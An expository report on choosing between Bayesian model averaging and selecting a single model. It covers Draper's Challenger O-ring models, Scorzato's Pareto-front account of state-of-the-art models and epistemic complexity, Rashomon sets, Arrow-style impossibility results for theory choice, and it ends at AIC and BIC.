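# Bayesian model averaging or a single best model: choosing among state-of-the-art predictive models

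## Models, predictions and the choice between one and many

Model selection and Bayesian model averaging (BMA) are two ways to make a prediction when a scientist has several models of the same phenomenon. Model selection picks one model and predicts as if it were the only one. BMA assumes that one of the models is true and averages all their predictions, weighting each by its model's probability given the data. A model is state of the art if no rival is more accurate without being less simple, or simpler without being less accurate, so many models can be state of the art at once. Luigi Scorzato writes that choosing among state-of-the-art models is "not conceptually problematic". Whether he is right depends on what a scientist gives up by choosing, which is easiest to see when the models disagree and somebody needs a forecast.

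### The Challenger forecast

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers had to decide whether to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next day. They expected a temperature of 31°F (about −1°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and there were good engineering reasons to think that cold made the rings more likely to fail. None of the 23 earlier flights on record had launched below 53°F.

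In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995), the statistician David Draper used that record to fit six models of the probability that the main O-ring in a joint would erode, a form of damage that contributes to failure. Two of them, the "logit" and "complementary log-log" models, link temperature to erosion by different S-shaped curves, and a third, the "quadratic" model, adds the square of the temperature to the logit model. The three curves nearly coincide over the temperatures at which shuttles had flown, but at 31°F the probability of erosion is 0.97 under the complementary log-log model, 0.90 under the logit model and 0.54 under the quadratic model.

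Averaging all six models gives an erosion probability of 0.88. The choice of model would probably not have changed the right decision, since even 0.54 is alarming for a rocket with several such joints. Draper found that averaging only reinforced the warning from an earlier analysis that used the logit model alone. The earlier analysis put the erosion probability between 0.5 and 1, with 90% confidence, but Draper's average widened the range to between 0.33 and 1. Challenger exploded shortly after take-off, and investigators traced the explosion to a failed joint.

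Several reasonable models can lead to different conclusions even with moderately large datasets. *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research* cites examples from epidemiology and research on educational inequality.

### Models, parameters and overfitting

In this report, a model is a set of assumptions from which predictions of measurable quantities follow. Draper divides a model into a structure and its parameters. The structure of the logit model is the shape of its curve. Its parameters are the numbers that the structure leaves unspecified and that are estimated from the data, such as how steeply the risk rises as the temperature drops. Some predictions are single numbers, while a probabilistic prediction gives a probability to each possible outcome, such as a 70% chance of rain. The models that a scientist compares form the candidate set.

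A model that fits past data closely can still predict new data poorly. Suppose a quantity y equals x, and a slightly faulty instrument reads 1.2, 1.7, 3.3, 3.8 and 5.1 at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The best-fitting straight line, y = 0.05 + 0.99x, misses every reading, by as much as 0.33. A polynomial of degree four has five coefficients, enough to pass through all five points exactly. At x = 6, where the true value is 6, the line gives 5.99 and the polynomial gives 13.2. The polynomial overfits, meaning that it fits the existing data better but predicts new data worse, because its extra coefficients have fitted the instrument's errors along with the trend.

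Real cases are usually milder. In a comment on the tutorial *Bayesian model averaging* by Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), Draper predicted body fat from 13 body measurements, using 251 cases. He computed ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time. They contained it for 95.0% of the cases he used for fitting and 86.4% of the cases he held back (give or take 3.3 points). When he simulated a dataset ten times as large, the figures were 90.6% and 89.2%, so the shortfall on the held-back cases had almost disappeared.

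Searching through many models can also produce overfitting, even if each model is simple. Draper describes a simulation by J. L. Adams in which the outcome was unrelated to any of the predictors. Adams tried 114 strategies for building a regression and recorded the p-value of each result, the probability that chance alone would produce a fit at least that good. The p-values should have averaged 0.5, but they averaged below 0.01 for every strategy that chose predictors by one of two standard methods. Testing the model on held-back data partly solves the problem, but Draper notes that small samples, where uncertainty about the model's structure is greatest, may have too few cases to split.

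### Seven heads in ten tosses

Bayesian probability has a built-in guard against overfitting, which a coin example can illustrate. A coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, and there are two candidate models. The fair-coin model fixes the probability of heads at 0.5, while the unknown-bias model treats it as a parameter, θ, between 0 and 1.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a model with its parameters at particular values. Seven heads in ten tosses can occur in 120 orders, so the likelihood is 120 × θ⁷ × (1 − θ)³. It equals 0.117 at θ = 0.5 and peaks at 0.267 at θ = 0.7. If we compare only best fits, the unknown-bias model is clearly better, just as the polynomial was.

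A prior is a probability distribution over something unknown before the data come in. Let the prior treat all values of θ as equally probable. The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model gave to the data, averaged over its parameters according to their prior:

marginal likelihood = ∫ likelihood(θ) × prior(θ) dθ

The marginal likelihood of the unknown-bias model is 1/11, or 0.091, because a uniform prior makes all eleven possible counts of heads, from 0 to 10, equally probable. The fair-coin model has no parameter to average over, so its marginal likelihood stays at 0.117, which is now the higher of the two. The unknown-bias model fits very well near θ = 0.7, but its prior also covers values such as 0.2, where seven heads had a probability below 0.001, and these lower the average.

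The posterior is the prior updated with the data. Under Bayes' theorem, it equals the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The posterior for θ has mean 8/12, or 0.667. For the models, the marginal likelihood replaces the likelihood. If both models were equally probable before the data, the posterior model probability is 0.117 / (0.117 + 0.091) = 0.56 for the fair coin and 0.44 for the unknown bias.

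Those weights depend on the prior for θ. If the tosser is sure that any bias favours heads, and so spreads the prior evenly over 0.5 to 1, the marginal likelihood of the unknown-bias model rises to 0.161. The posterior probability of the fair coin falls to 0.42, so the same ten tosses now favour the unknown-bias model. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, warns that model weights are typically quite sensitive to such assumptions, and that larger samples do not remove the sensitivity. *ELISA* (2026), which presents software for analysing X-ray and gamma-ray spectra in astronomy, includes the same caution in its account of BMA.

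### Scoring a prediction

Squared error is the square of the difference between a predicted number and the actual one. At x = 6 the straight line's squared error was 0.0001 and the polynomial's was about 52. For a probabilistic prediction the usual measure is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Higher is better. A forecaster who was certain of the outcome and right scores 0, and one who gave the outcome no chance at all scores minus infinity. (Some writers, including Sroka, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging*, put a minus sign in front, so that lower is better.)

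With the even prior over 0 to 1, the forecasts for an eleventh toss score as follows, in natural logarithms:

| Forecast | Weight | Probability of heads | Log score if heads | Log score if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.56 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Unknown bias | 0.44 | 0.67 | −0.41 | −1.10 |
| BMA | – | 0.57 | −0.56 | −0.85 |

Whichever way the coin lands, one of the two models scores better than their average. The forecaster does not know in advance which one, and the argument for BMA is based on its expected score.

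Hinne, Gronau and colleagues (2020), in *A Conceptual Introduction to Bayesian Model Averaging*, illustrate the choice with a late train. A passenger thinks the cause is a slow freight train with probability 0.60, a hailstorm with probability 0.25 and a serious accident with probability 0.15. The freight train would mean a short wait and the accident a wait of several hours. The passenger wants to know how long the wait will be rather than what caused it, and a passenger who plans on the freight train alone has a 40% chance of planning on the wrong cause. Steel similarly argues that selection may suit someone who wants to identify the true model and knows it is in the candidate set, but that someone who wants a prediction has no reason to commit to one model. The choice matters much less when one model holds nearly all the posterior probability, and *Model Uncertainty under Non-Gaussian Errors*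 (2026) accepts selection as a simplified solution in that situation.

### What to average

Averaging across models makes sense only for a quantity that means the same thing in every model. The steepness parameters of the logit and complementary log-log models belong to different curves, so their average describes neither curve. The probability of erosion at 31°F, however, has the same meaning in all six of Draper's models. He points out that a future observation always means the same thing across models, whereas a parameter may not. Fragoso and Louzada Neto (2015), in *Bayesian model averaging*, therefore treat averaged estimates and averaged predictions as separate uses of BMA.

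Even when a parameter keeps its meaning across models, averaging it before predicting can give a different answer from averaging the models' predictions. The averaged probability of heads is 0.573, and squaring it gives 0.328 for two heads in the next two tosses. The two models predict 0.250 and 0.462 for that event, and the weighted average of these predictions is 0.342, which is the figure BMA uses. Squaring the averaged probability leaves out the remaining doubt about the coin. A first head would be some evidence of bias, and would make a second more probable.

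The word "ensemble" can refer to two different things. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University used ten econometric models and twelve scenarios to project oil prices to 2020. Each scenario was a set of assumptions about factors such as supply, demand and growth. Ten models run under one scenario form a multi-model ensemble, which can show uncertainty about model structure but not about the inputs. One model run under all twelve scenarios forms an ensemble of runs, which can show uncertainty about the inputs but not about the structure.

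Draper shows how much this can matter. The ten models under the central scenario, weighted equally, predicted a 1986 price of about 39 dollars a barrel, with a 90% range of 27 to 51. The actual price was about 13 dollars. He then spread probability over all twelve scenarios and allowed for error within each model, which widened the 90% range to 20 to 92 dollars. This range better reflected the uncertainty, though 13 dollars still fell just below the lowest 1% of the distribution. Draper had to choose the scenario probabilities and the size of the within-model errors himself, years after the price was known, but he reports that other scenario probabilities led to similar conclusions.

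### How the method developed

Hinne and colleagues trace the idea of averaging over models to Jevons in 1874 and Jeffreys in 1939. The economist Edward Leamer described BMA in its present form in his 1978 book *Specification Searches*. He also co-wrote *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, Hodges and colleagues, 1987), which proposed a programme of work on the subject to the US National Science Foundation.

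Few people used Bayesian model averaging at first. *Model Selection and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Graphical Models* (Madigan and Raftery, 1991) attributed this to integrals that were hard to compute and to the number of possible models. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ models of one common type. Madigan and Raftery proposed "Occam's window", which discards any model whose posterior probability is less than a twentieth of the best model's, or that contains a simpler and more probable model, and then averages the rest. They defended this selection before averaging on principle rather than as a shortcut, arguing that scientists drop theories that predict much worse than their rivals. The journal version, Madigan and Raftery (1994), came out in the same year that Draper read his paper to the Royal Statistical Society.

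By the end of the decade, faster computers and new simulation methods had made the calculations feasible, and the 1999 tutorial by Hoeting and colleagues gave the field a common reference. *On the Development of Probabilistic Projections of Country-level Progress* (2025) quotes the tutorial's complaint that "standard statistical practice ignores model uncertainty" to justify using BMA for United Nations education targets. Fragoso and Louzada Neto found 587 journal articles that applied or developed the method between 1996 and 2014. *Which Text Matters* (2026) calls BMA the workhorse of economics for sorting through dozens of competing predictors. But it also finds that in regressions using measures taken from texts such as central bank statements, researchers who have many defensible measures overwhelmingly choose just one.

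## Which models count as state of the art

Selecting or averaging models requires a set of candidates, and measurements alone cannot determine that set, because infinitely many models fit any finite set of measurements. The easiest way to produce another is to take a model that fails somewhere and add an excuse, such as "the thermometer was faulty on Tuesday". Successful predictions are not enough to determine the set either. *A simple model of scientific progress* (Scorzato, 2016) describes a professor with many students, each of whom extends a theory with a different arbitrary assumption. Together they predict every possible result of a coming experiment, so one of them will be right, but only by luck.

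Scientists usually agree on which models to take seriously. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) tries to state the rule they often unknowingly follow. The rule has two criteria, a model's accuracy and the complexity of its assumptions.

### Ruling models out

Scorzato prefers model A to model B if A is at least as simple and as accurate as B, and is either simpler or more accurate by more than the uncertainty of the comparison. The state of the art is the set of models to which no other model is preferred. He calls the remaining models "ruled-out". In other fields, a model that rules out another is said to "dominate" it, and the models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front.

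Five invented models illustrate the rule. Complexity here is the number of assumptions, and error is the typical gap between prediction and measurement.

| Model | Complexity | Error | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5% | State of the art |
| B | 4 | 2% | State of the art |
| C | 5 | 2.5% | Ruled out by B |
| D | 9 | 0.4% | State of the art |
| E | 9 | 1% | Ruled out by D |

B rules out C because B is simpler and more accurate. D rules out E because D is more accurate and has the same number of assumptions. Among A, B and D, every gain in accuracy requires extra assumptions, so none of them rules out another. E is more accurate than A and B, so a ruled-out model can predict better than a state-of-the-art one. A model's status also depends on which rivals people have thought of. For example, E would have been state of the art until someone invented D.

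Quantum mechanics is more accurate and more complex than classical mechanics, roughly as D is compared with B. Scorzato argues that quantum mechanics ruled out a set of separate laws, such as Planck's for the radiation of hot bodies and Bohr's for the atom, which physicists had devised one by one as they discovered new phenomena. Some theories based on Newton's mechanics remain state of the art wherever quantum effects are too small to detect.

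The state of the art includes two odd cases, one at each end of the front. The first is a theory with almost no assumptions and no empirical content, which is included because nothing is simpler. The second is the bare collection of all experimental reports, which is included because nothing agrees better with the experiments. Scorzato accepts both, saying that there is no unambiguous way to exclude them and probably no need to. A state-of-the-art model is therefore not necessarily useful for prediction, since the collection of reports gives no forecast for a new case.

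### Models that cover different ground

Scorzato treats the range of phenomena a model covers as part of its accuracy. Accuracy has one dimension for each quantity to be predicted, and a model that makes no prediction for a quantity counts as very inaccurate on it. A model rules out a rival only if it is at least as accurate on every quantity. Suppose the errors in the table are for temperature, and someone also checks rainfall, where B is wrong by 6% and C by 3%. C now beats B on one quantity and is state of the art again. Similarly, a precise model with a narrow scope and a rough model with a broad one can both be state of the art, and the choice between them depends on the application.

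This leniency becomes a problem when people count many quantities, because a model can then more easily beat each of its simpler rivals on at least one of them. With enough quantities, the rule excludes hardly any models.

Scorzato deals with this by adding a step in which scientists compare the extra assumptions each model needs. For example, model M1 might explain only experiment 1, and model M2 only experiment 2, so scientists can't choose between them on accuracy alone. If each model is given the added assumption that the experiment it fails to explain was unreliable, the two become equally accurate, and only their complexity is left to compare.

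Say that M1 takes 20 words to state, M2 takes 18, and each excuse takes 3. With one excuse each, the patched models take 23 and 21 words. A gap of two words is too small to trust, so both stay. If ten more experiments agree with M1 but not with M2, the patched M1 still takes 23 words, while the patched M2 needs eleven excuses and takes 51. The patched M1 now rules out the patched M2. The original M2, without excuses, can stay as a rougher model if it is clearly simpler than M1.

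### A dispute in biochemistry

Scorzato's *The oxidative phosophorylation controversy in the light of epistemic complexity* applies this procedure to an argument that ran from 1961 to 1977. Cells store the energy from respiration in a molecule called ATP, and biochemists disagreed about how the energy gets there. In 1953, E. C. Slater proposed that an undiscovered chemical, X, carried it. In 1961, Peter Mitchell proposed instead that enzymes pump protons across a membrane inside the cell, creating an electrochemical gradient that powers ATP production.

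Scorzato gives each assumption a T-shirt size. X is an S, since it resembled a mechanism that biochemists already knew, and the proton pump is an M. On these estimates there was little reason to prefer Mitchell's hypothesis in 1961, which would explain why few people took it up. Slater's hypothesis then came to need more assumptions. Between 1956 and 1972 researchers published at least seventeen claims to have isolated X, none of which held up, and each careful attempt that failed required another assumption to explain why X had not been found. In 1966 Jagendorf and Uribe showed that chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis, could make ATP in the dark if the experimenters created a proton gradient artificially. To account for this, Slater's hypothesis needed a separate model for chloroplasts (another M), while Mitchell's needed a small adaptation (an S).

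In 1974 Racker and Stoeckenius built artificial vesicles that contained a light-driven proton pump from bacteria but no respiratory enzymes that could have produced X. The vesicles made ATP when exposed to light. To explain this result, Slater's hypothesis would have had to include Mitchell's pump, X, and a reason why the pump had no real effect in living cells. It would then have included all of Mitchell's assumptions and added others, so no measure of complexity was needed to tell which model was simpler.

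The estimates would have been most useful in the late 1960s, but they are inconclusive for that period. Scorzato says that different estimates were still understandable then, and he assigned the sizes himself, knowing the outcome. Slater's 1971 review listed eight problems for each hypothesis, so a simple count would have been tied, although the review supports the idea that scientists weigh models by the difficulties each one faces.

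### Incomparable or nearly tied

A, B and D are equally good only in the sense that, in any pair of them, each model is better on one criterion and worse on the other. Their errors differ by a factor of more than ten. People also use "equally good" in a different sense, for models with almost the same accuracy.

Machine learning researchers call a group of nearly tied models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Under the usual definition, given in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), the set contains all models of a given type whose error on the data is within a tolerance ε of the best model's. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) extends the definition to several measures of performance, each with its own tolerance, much as Scorzato allows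 accuracy to have several dimensions. Neither definition takes complexity into account.

With a tolerance of one percentage point, the Rashomon set of the five models is D and E, while the state of the art is A, B and D. D and E are nearly tied, but D is better and no more complex, so they are not incomparable. A, B and D are incomparable without being nearly tied. A sixth model with 7 assumptions and an error of 0.9% would be both nearly tied and incomparable with D, and it would join the state of the art because it is simpler than D.

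A scientist choosing between B and D can weigh five assumptions against 1.6 points of error. But when models are nearly tied, past accuracy gives almost no guidance for choosing between them, yet they may disagree sharply about a new case, as the Challenger curves did at 31°F.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that there is no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity when the Rashomon set is large. Noisy data leave many models nearly tied, and these are likely to include a simple one if simple functions can approximate the complex ones well. A scientist can then choose the simple model and lose almost no accuracy. Under Scorzato's rule, the simple model would rule out every complex one whose advantage is too small to establish, leaving few models on the front. The argument may fail when the phenomenon itself is complicated, because simple functions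 may then approximate the complex ones poorly.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* describes listing all the nearly tied models as generally intractable, although researchers can do it for restricted types such as sparse decision trees. Listing all the state-of-the-art models is harder still, because Scorzato's definition does not limit the search to one type of model.

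### Any theory in one symbol

The table took complexity for granted. The natural way to measure it is the length of a model's assumptions when someone writes them down, but length depends on the choice of language. Anyone can rearrange an equation so that one side is zero, so that y = 2x becomes y − 2x = 0. Several equations can become one if we square their left-hand sides and add them up, since a sum of squares is zero only when every term is zero. If we then call the whole left-hand side Ξ (the Greek letter xi), the theory reads:

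Ξ = 0

The trick works equally well for all of physics and for a conspiracy theory. It would give every model in the table the same complexity, so D would rule out all the others because it is the most accurate. The Pareto front would then contain only D, with no trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

Banning artificial concepts is not a good solution, because science often progresses by introducing concepts that look strange at first. Scorzato (2014), in *On The Role Of Simplicity In Science*, gives quarks as an example. He argues that the trouble with Ξ is that nobody can measure it properly, and the 2025 paper turns this into a definition of what he calls epistemic complexity:

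complexity of M = the shortest length of the assumptions, among all formulations equivalent to M

Two formulations are equivalent if they are both logically and empirically equivalent. Logical equivalence means that each translates into the other. Empirical equivalence means that whatever people can measure in one, they can measure in the other with the same precision and outcome. Every formulation must list some quantities that it treats as directly measurable, and these must be enough to define all the other measurable ones.

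Scorzato also requires the result of a single direct measurement to be a central value inside a convex error range, meaning that every value between any two points in the range is in the range too. A thermometer reading of 20 ± 1°C meets this requirement, but "either 20 ± 1°C or 30 ± 1°C" does not, because it excludes the temperatures between 21°C and 29°C.

This requirement breaks the symmetry in a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain future moment, or if it is blue and not observed before then. "Bleen" swaps the colours. The statement "all emeralds are grue" fits every observation so far as well as "all emeralds are green", and is just as short. Suppose someone first sees an emerald at about that moment and measures it as green, with a clock accurate to within a minute. In ordinary terms, the result is a single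 range, green give or take a minute. In Goodman's terms, the range splits in two, because the emerald is grue if the moment had not yet come and bleen if it had.

A defender of grue can close the gap by reporting a wider range, which loses accuracy, or a narrower one, which overstates the instruments' precision. The only other option is to postulate a new quantity that instruments can detect directly, which makes the theory longer. Green therefore has an advantage over grue that is not a matter of taste.

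The 2014 paper has a more realistic example, a frictionless ball on a mushroom-shaped billiard table. The ordinary laws of motion for the ball take about 35 characters, plus a few for the shape of the table. If we label each path by the ball's starting position and momentum, the law shrinks to "the label is constant". But the motion is chaotic, so paths that start close together soon separate. After a few bounces, a one-millimetre range of positions corresponds to many tiny, separate ranges of labels, and no single measurement can pick out a label with the original precision. If we kept measuring positions, we would have to add formulas that connect them to labels, and these formulas grow longer with every bounce.

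Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, extends the argument to neural networks that sort pictures into cats and dogs. The network's final layer amounts to one number, so the whole model has a single parameter when stated in terms of that number. However, changes to a picture that no human can see may flip the number from almost certainly "cat" to almost certainly "dog". Scorzato concludes that the number is not a measurable property of the picture. He notes that this rules out one short formulation but does not prove that every other would fail.

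The remedy works less well for the simple curves that statisticians often compare. The overfitted polynomial in the earlier example becomes a straight line if we replace x with a new variable, z, equal to the polynomial itself. Scorzato conceded in 2014 that his measure does not settle such cases, because z is also measurable. Convexity does not help, since a smooth change of scale turns one unbroken range into another. He replies that real theories have far more consequences than a single curve. If x is temperature, it also appears in many other laws, and a scientist who adopted z would have to translate all of them. This is a reasonable answer for physics, but it makes the complexity of a small statistical model depend on the science around it.

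### Estimating the shortest statement

Scorzato describes epistemic complexity as precisely defined but, like other quantities in science, only possible to estimate approximately. In practice he estimates it by the length of the assumptions as scientists ordinarily state them. In *Science and Illusions*, Scorzato (2016) justifies this for theories that draw on many background fields, because a radically new language is unlikely to save words there without making the link to measurements more cumbersome.

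The usual statement of a model, though, gives only an upper limit on the length of its shortest statement. Two models usually stated in 40 and 60 words might take 38 and 30 at their shortest, which would reverse their ranking. Estimates are most reliable when two models share most of their assumptions, because then only the differences matter. For example, special relativity and the older Galilean relativity differ in one postulate: in special relativity the speed of light is the same for all observers in uniform motion, while in Galilean relativity intervals of time and space are. The two postulates are about equally long, so any assumptions added to explain away Galilean relativity's wrong predictions would clearly make it the more complex theory.

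Scorzato says that when theories combine assumptions from many fields, scientists often cannot tell which of two is simpler. He advises them to treat the two as equal and look for an experiment that separates them. He gives gravity as an example. Shortly before astronomers observed the bending of starlight in 1919, Newton's theory could match general relativity with a few extra assumptions, such as an unknown cause for the irregularity in Mercury's orbit, and it was not yet clearly more complex. Scorzato suggests that Einstein probably thought it was more complex. If so, Einstein and most other physicists would have disagreed about which theories were state of the art.

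The front is more robust than these difficulties suggest, because it depends only on the order of the complexities. Counting characters instead of assumptions would leave it unchanged if the models stayed in the same order. In the table, D stays on the front whatever its complexity, because it is the most accurate model. E would return to the front if it could be stated with 8 assumptions instead of 9, which would make it simpler than D. C would have to drop from 5 assumptions to 3 to return. If A turned out to need 4 assumptions, B would rule it out.

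The rule is also ambiguous when models are nearly tied. Suppose B is definitely more accurate than C, but nobody can tell which is simpler. If we treat their complexities as equal, as Scorzato advises, B rules out C, but if we must first establish that B is no more complex, C stays. This stricter reading keeps more models on the front, especially when the models are complex. Scorzato expects the state of the art to broaden as models become more complex, because it gets harder to check whether each small variation belongs. He considers the state of the art very difficult to identify for deep neural networks.

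A different measure of simplicity might also produce a different order. Scorzato argues that acceptable measures will mostly agree on real theories, since they apply to short and very similar statements, but he calls the argument "far from conclusive". (Information criteria, which penalise a model for its number of parameters, apply only to models with a common parametrisation.) In 2025 he challenged critics to find a case in which his rule contradicts a broad scientific consensus, and said that nobody had published one. By design, such tests use undisputed cases, where the gap in complexity is usually large. They provide little evidence about closely matched candidates, for which the choice between selecting and averaging matters most.

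### The choice that remains

Several models usually remain after others have been ruled out. Scorzato writes that "the selection between different SotA [state-of-the-art] models is not conceptually problematic". He says scientists can keep only the models that are precise enough for the application, use a Bayesian model average, or do both.

Discarding ruled-out models is harmless for the first method, because whenever a ruled-out model is precise enough, so is a rival that is no more complex. For example, if an application tolerates an error of 3%, both B and C qualify, but B is simpler.

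A ruled-out model can still improve an average. If B's prediction for some quantity is 2% too low and C's is 2.5% too high, their average is only 0.25% too high, which is smaller than D's typical error. Scorzato would keep ruled-out models out of the average, on the ground that "no evidence can ever prefer them over some state-of-the-art model". Madigan and Raftery's Occam's window reflects a similar worry, and *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) objects that BMA includes many models that are implausible given the data. But Scorzato's reason is hard to reconcile with his view in 2016 that new experiments can bring an outdated theory back.

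The Challenger models show another drawback. The quadratic model is the logit model with an extra term, and Scorzato counts added parameters as a clear case of greater complexity. If the 23 flights could not establish that the extra term improved accuracy, the quadratic model would be ruled out in favor of the simpler logit model. The average would then omit the quadratic model's much lower probability of erosion. Omitting it would have strengthened a warning that turned out to be right, but it would also have hidden how little anyone could infer from the earlier flights about a launch at 31°F.

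The two methods can also disagree with each other. With a tolerance of 3%, a scientist would use B alone, whereas an average would mix the predictions of A, B and D. Scorzato suggests that complexity can help to set the prior probabilities for such an average, but a measure of complexity does not determine how strongly to favour simplicity. A starts out 128 times as probable as D if each extra assumption halves a model's prior probability, but only 1.6 times as probable if it takes ten extra assumptions to halve it. Scorzato acknowledged in 2016 that a Bayesian prediction from the state of the art requires "some choice of trade-off between simplicity and accuracy", and the Pareto front does not provide one.

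## Whether a single score can rank accuracy against simplicity

A single score that specified how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in simplicity would rank the models on the Pareto front and identify one as the best. Some philosophers doubt that an acceptable score exists for scientific theories in general. Statisticians have nevertheless built several scores, and programs that search data for equations use them to choose a formula. This use gives some evidence of how well the scores work.

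### Many rules or none

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria that scientists share: accuracy, consistency (with itself and with other accepted theories), scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new findings). He saw two difficulties in using them.

The first is that the criteria are imprecise. Predicting a planet's position took about as much work in Copernicus's Sun-centred system as in Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. But to explain the general pattern of the planets' motions, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Whether Copernicus's system was simpler therefore depended on whether an astronomer measured simplicity by the work of calculation or by the number of circles.

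The criteria can also conflict, and so can different parts of one criterion. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the older phlogiston theory hardly addressed. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble each other more than their ores do. Chemists disagreed about which mattered more, and Kuhn argued that neither side broke any rule of science.

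Kuhn concluded that there is "no neutral algorithm for theory choice", meaning that many rules for combining the criteria are acceptable and nothing singles out the right one. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, distinguishes this from the worse possibility that no rule is acceptable at all. Okasha argues that this possibility is a real threat, using a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

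Okasha treats each criterion as a voter that ranks the theories from best to worst, and looks for a rule that turns these rankings into an overall one. Arrow's four conditions then become:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives an overall ranking however the criteria rank the theories.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every criterion ranks X above Y, then X is above Y overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of X and Y depends only on how each criterion orders X and Y, and not on any third theory.
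- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no criterion such that a theory that does better on it always comes out better overall.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all four conditions if there are at least three theories. Suppose, for example, that the order from best to worst is X, Y, Z for accuracy; Y, Z, X for simplicity; and Z, X, Y for scope. Under majority voting, X beats Y on two of the three criteria, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so there is no overall ranking.

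One response is to rank models by accuracy and use simplicity only to break ties. This makes accuracy a dictator but satisfies the other three conditions. Okasha rejects it because real data contain errors, so a rule that always picks the best-fitting model will overfit.

### What rankings leave out

Two criteria are enough to show the problem with ranking models on the Pareto front. Model A has 2 assumptions and an error of 5%, B has 4 and 2%, and D has 9 and 0.4%. B is more accurate but less simple than A, and D is more accurate but less simple than B. If a rule uses only the rankings, these two comparisons are identical, and a rule that treats like cases alike must decide them the same way. If the rule favors accuracy, D comes first. If it favors simplicity, A comes first. Otherwise all three tie, as they did on the Pareto front. B can never come first on its own, although many scientists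 would choose it.

The rankings don't show how large the differences are. Going from A to B reduces error by 3 points and adds two assumptions, while going from B to D reduces it by only 1.6 points and adds five. The rankings would be the same if B had 8 assumptions and an error of 4.9%, even though its gain in accuracy would then not justify the added assumptions.

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argues that Arrow's theorem does not apply to theories, because its first condition, an unrestricted domain, is unreasonable for them. A theory that is simpler than another could not have been less simple, whereas voters could have had other preferences. Only the ranking by accuracy changes with the data, and even that is partly fixed. For example, the best parabola always fits at least as well as the best straight line, because every straight line is a parabola with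 one coefficient equal to zero. Morreau's toy model of science, with seven theories and two criteria, allows at most 511 combinations of rankings, while an unrestricted domain would contain more than 2.2 billion.

In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, a reply to critics, Okasha (2015) accepts their point about simplicity but not their conclusion. Mathematicians have proved results like Arrow's for much smaller domains, and nobody had shown that the domain for theories was small enough to escape them. Okasha reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark, that an acceptable rule exists if there are two criteria, one of them fixed, and neither has ties. But for at least one pair among any three theories, a single criterion always decides the order.

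Morreau himself proved that a version of the problem returns when one rule must apply to many different sets of theories and treat like cases alike. If the sets are varied enough, no such rule can satisfy both weak Pareto and non-dictatorship. He left open whether the sets in real science are that varied. The dispute over domains matters little for a scientist comparing A, B and D, because even if an acceptable rule exists, the rankings provide no basis for putting B above or below the others.

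### Numbers and grades

Okasha takes his solution from the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that Arrow's result depends on using rankings alone. Acceptable rules exist if the criteria are measured in numbers that are comparable to some degree. Each criterion can have its own unit, as long as its scale has a true zero and no negative values. Percentage comparisons then make sense, so we can say that B has 60% less error than A and 100% more assumptions.

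Too many rules are then available, and they can disagree about which model is best. Multiplying error by complexity gives 10 for A, 8 for B and 3.6 for D, so D is best. Multiplying error by the square of complexity gives 20, 32 and 32.4, so A is best. Both rules satisfy weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship, and a change of units would not affect either ranking. Okasha acknowledges that escaping Arrow's impossibility result in this way seems to lead straight back to Kuhn's view that there is no unique rule for choosing between theories.

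Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that the numbers a single score needs are usually available. Biologists in the 1940s who debated whether genes consist of protein or DNA had no parameters to count, and scientists can at best rank theories by fruitfulness. Even measures of fit are partly conventional, since one could add up the fourth powers of the errors instead of their squares. Okasha replied that he had claimed only that the way out works in some cases. Most of the models in this report are favourable cases, because they make numerical predictions and people can at least estimate their complexity.

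In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) proposes grading theories, an approach between ranking them and scoring them numerically. A scientist grades each theory on each criterion, using one scale from "Excellent" to "Poor" or "Bad", and the theory's overall grade is the median of these grades. If two theories tie, the grades on either side of the median decide, and a theory whose grades are closer together can win. Infinitely many rules for combining grades satisfy his versions of Arrow's conditions. He narrows them to one by adding a condition that limits the effect of exaggerated grades when two theories have opposite strengths.

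In his example, an astronomer around 1600 grades Ptolemy "Good" for accuracy, "Good" for consistency and "Fair" for simplicity, and Copernicus "Good", "Bad" and "Very Good". Both medians are "Good", and Ptolemy wins because his grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus wins. The method gives a definite answer, but the astronomer has to choose the weights, and Kuhn said no rule could make that choice.

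### AIC and BIC

Statisticians avoid arbitrary weights by deriving the exchange rate from a stated goal. Two of the best-known scores are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L

L is the model's likelihood at its best-fitting parameter values, k is the number of fitted parameters, and N is the number of data points. Lower is better for both scores. The term −2 ln L measures how badly the model fits, and the other term penalizes complexity.

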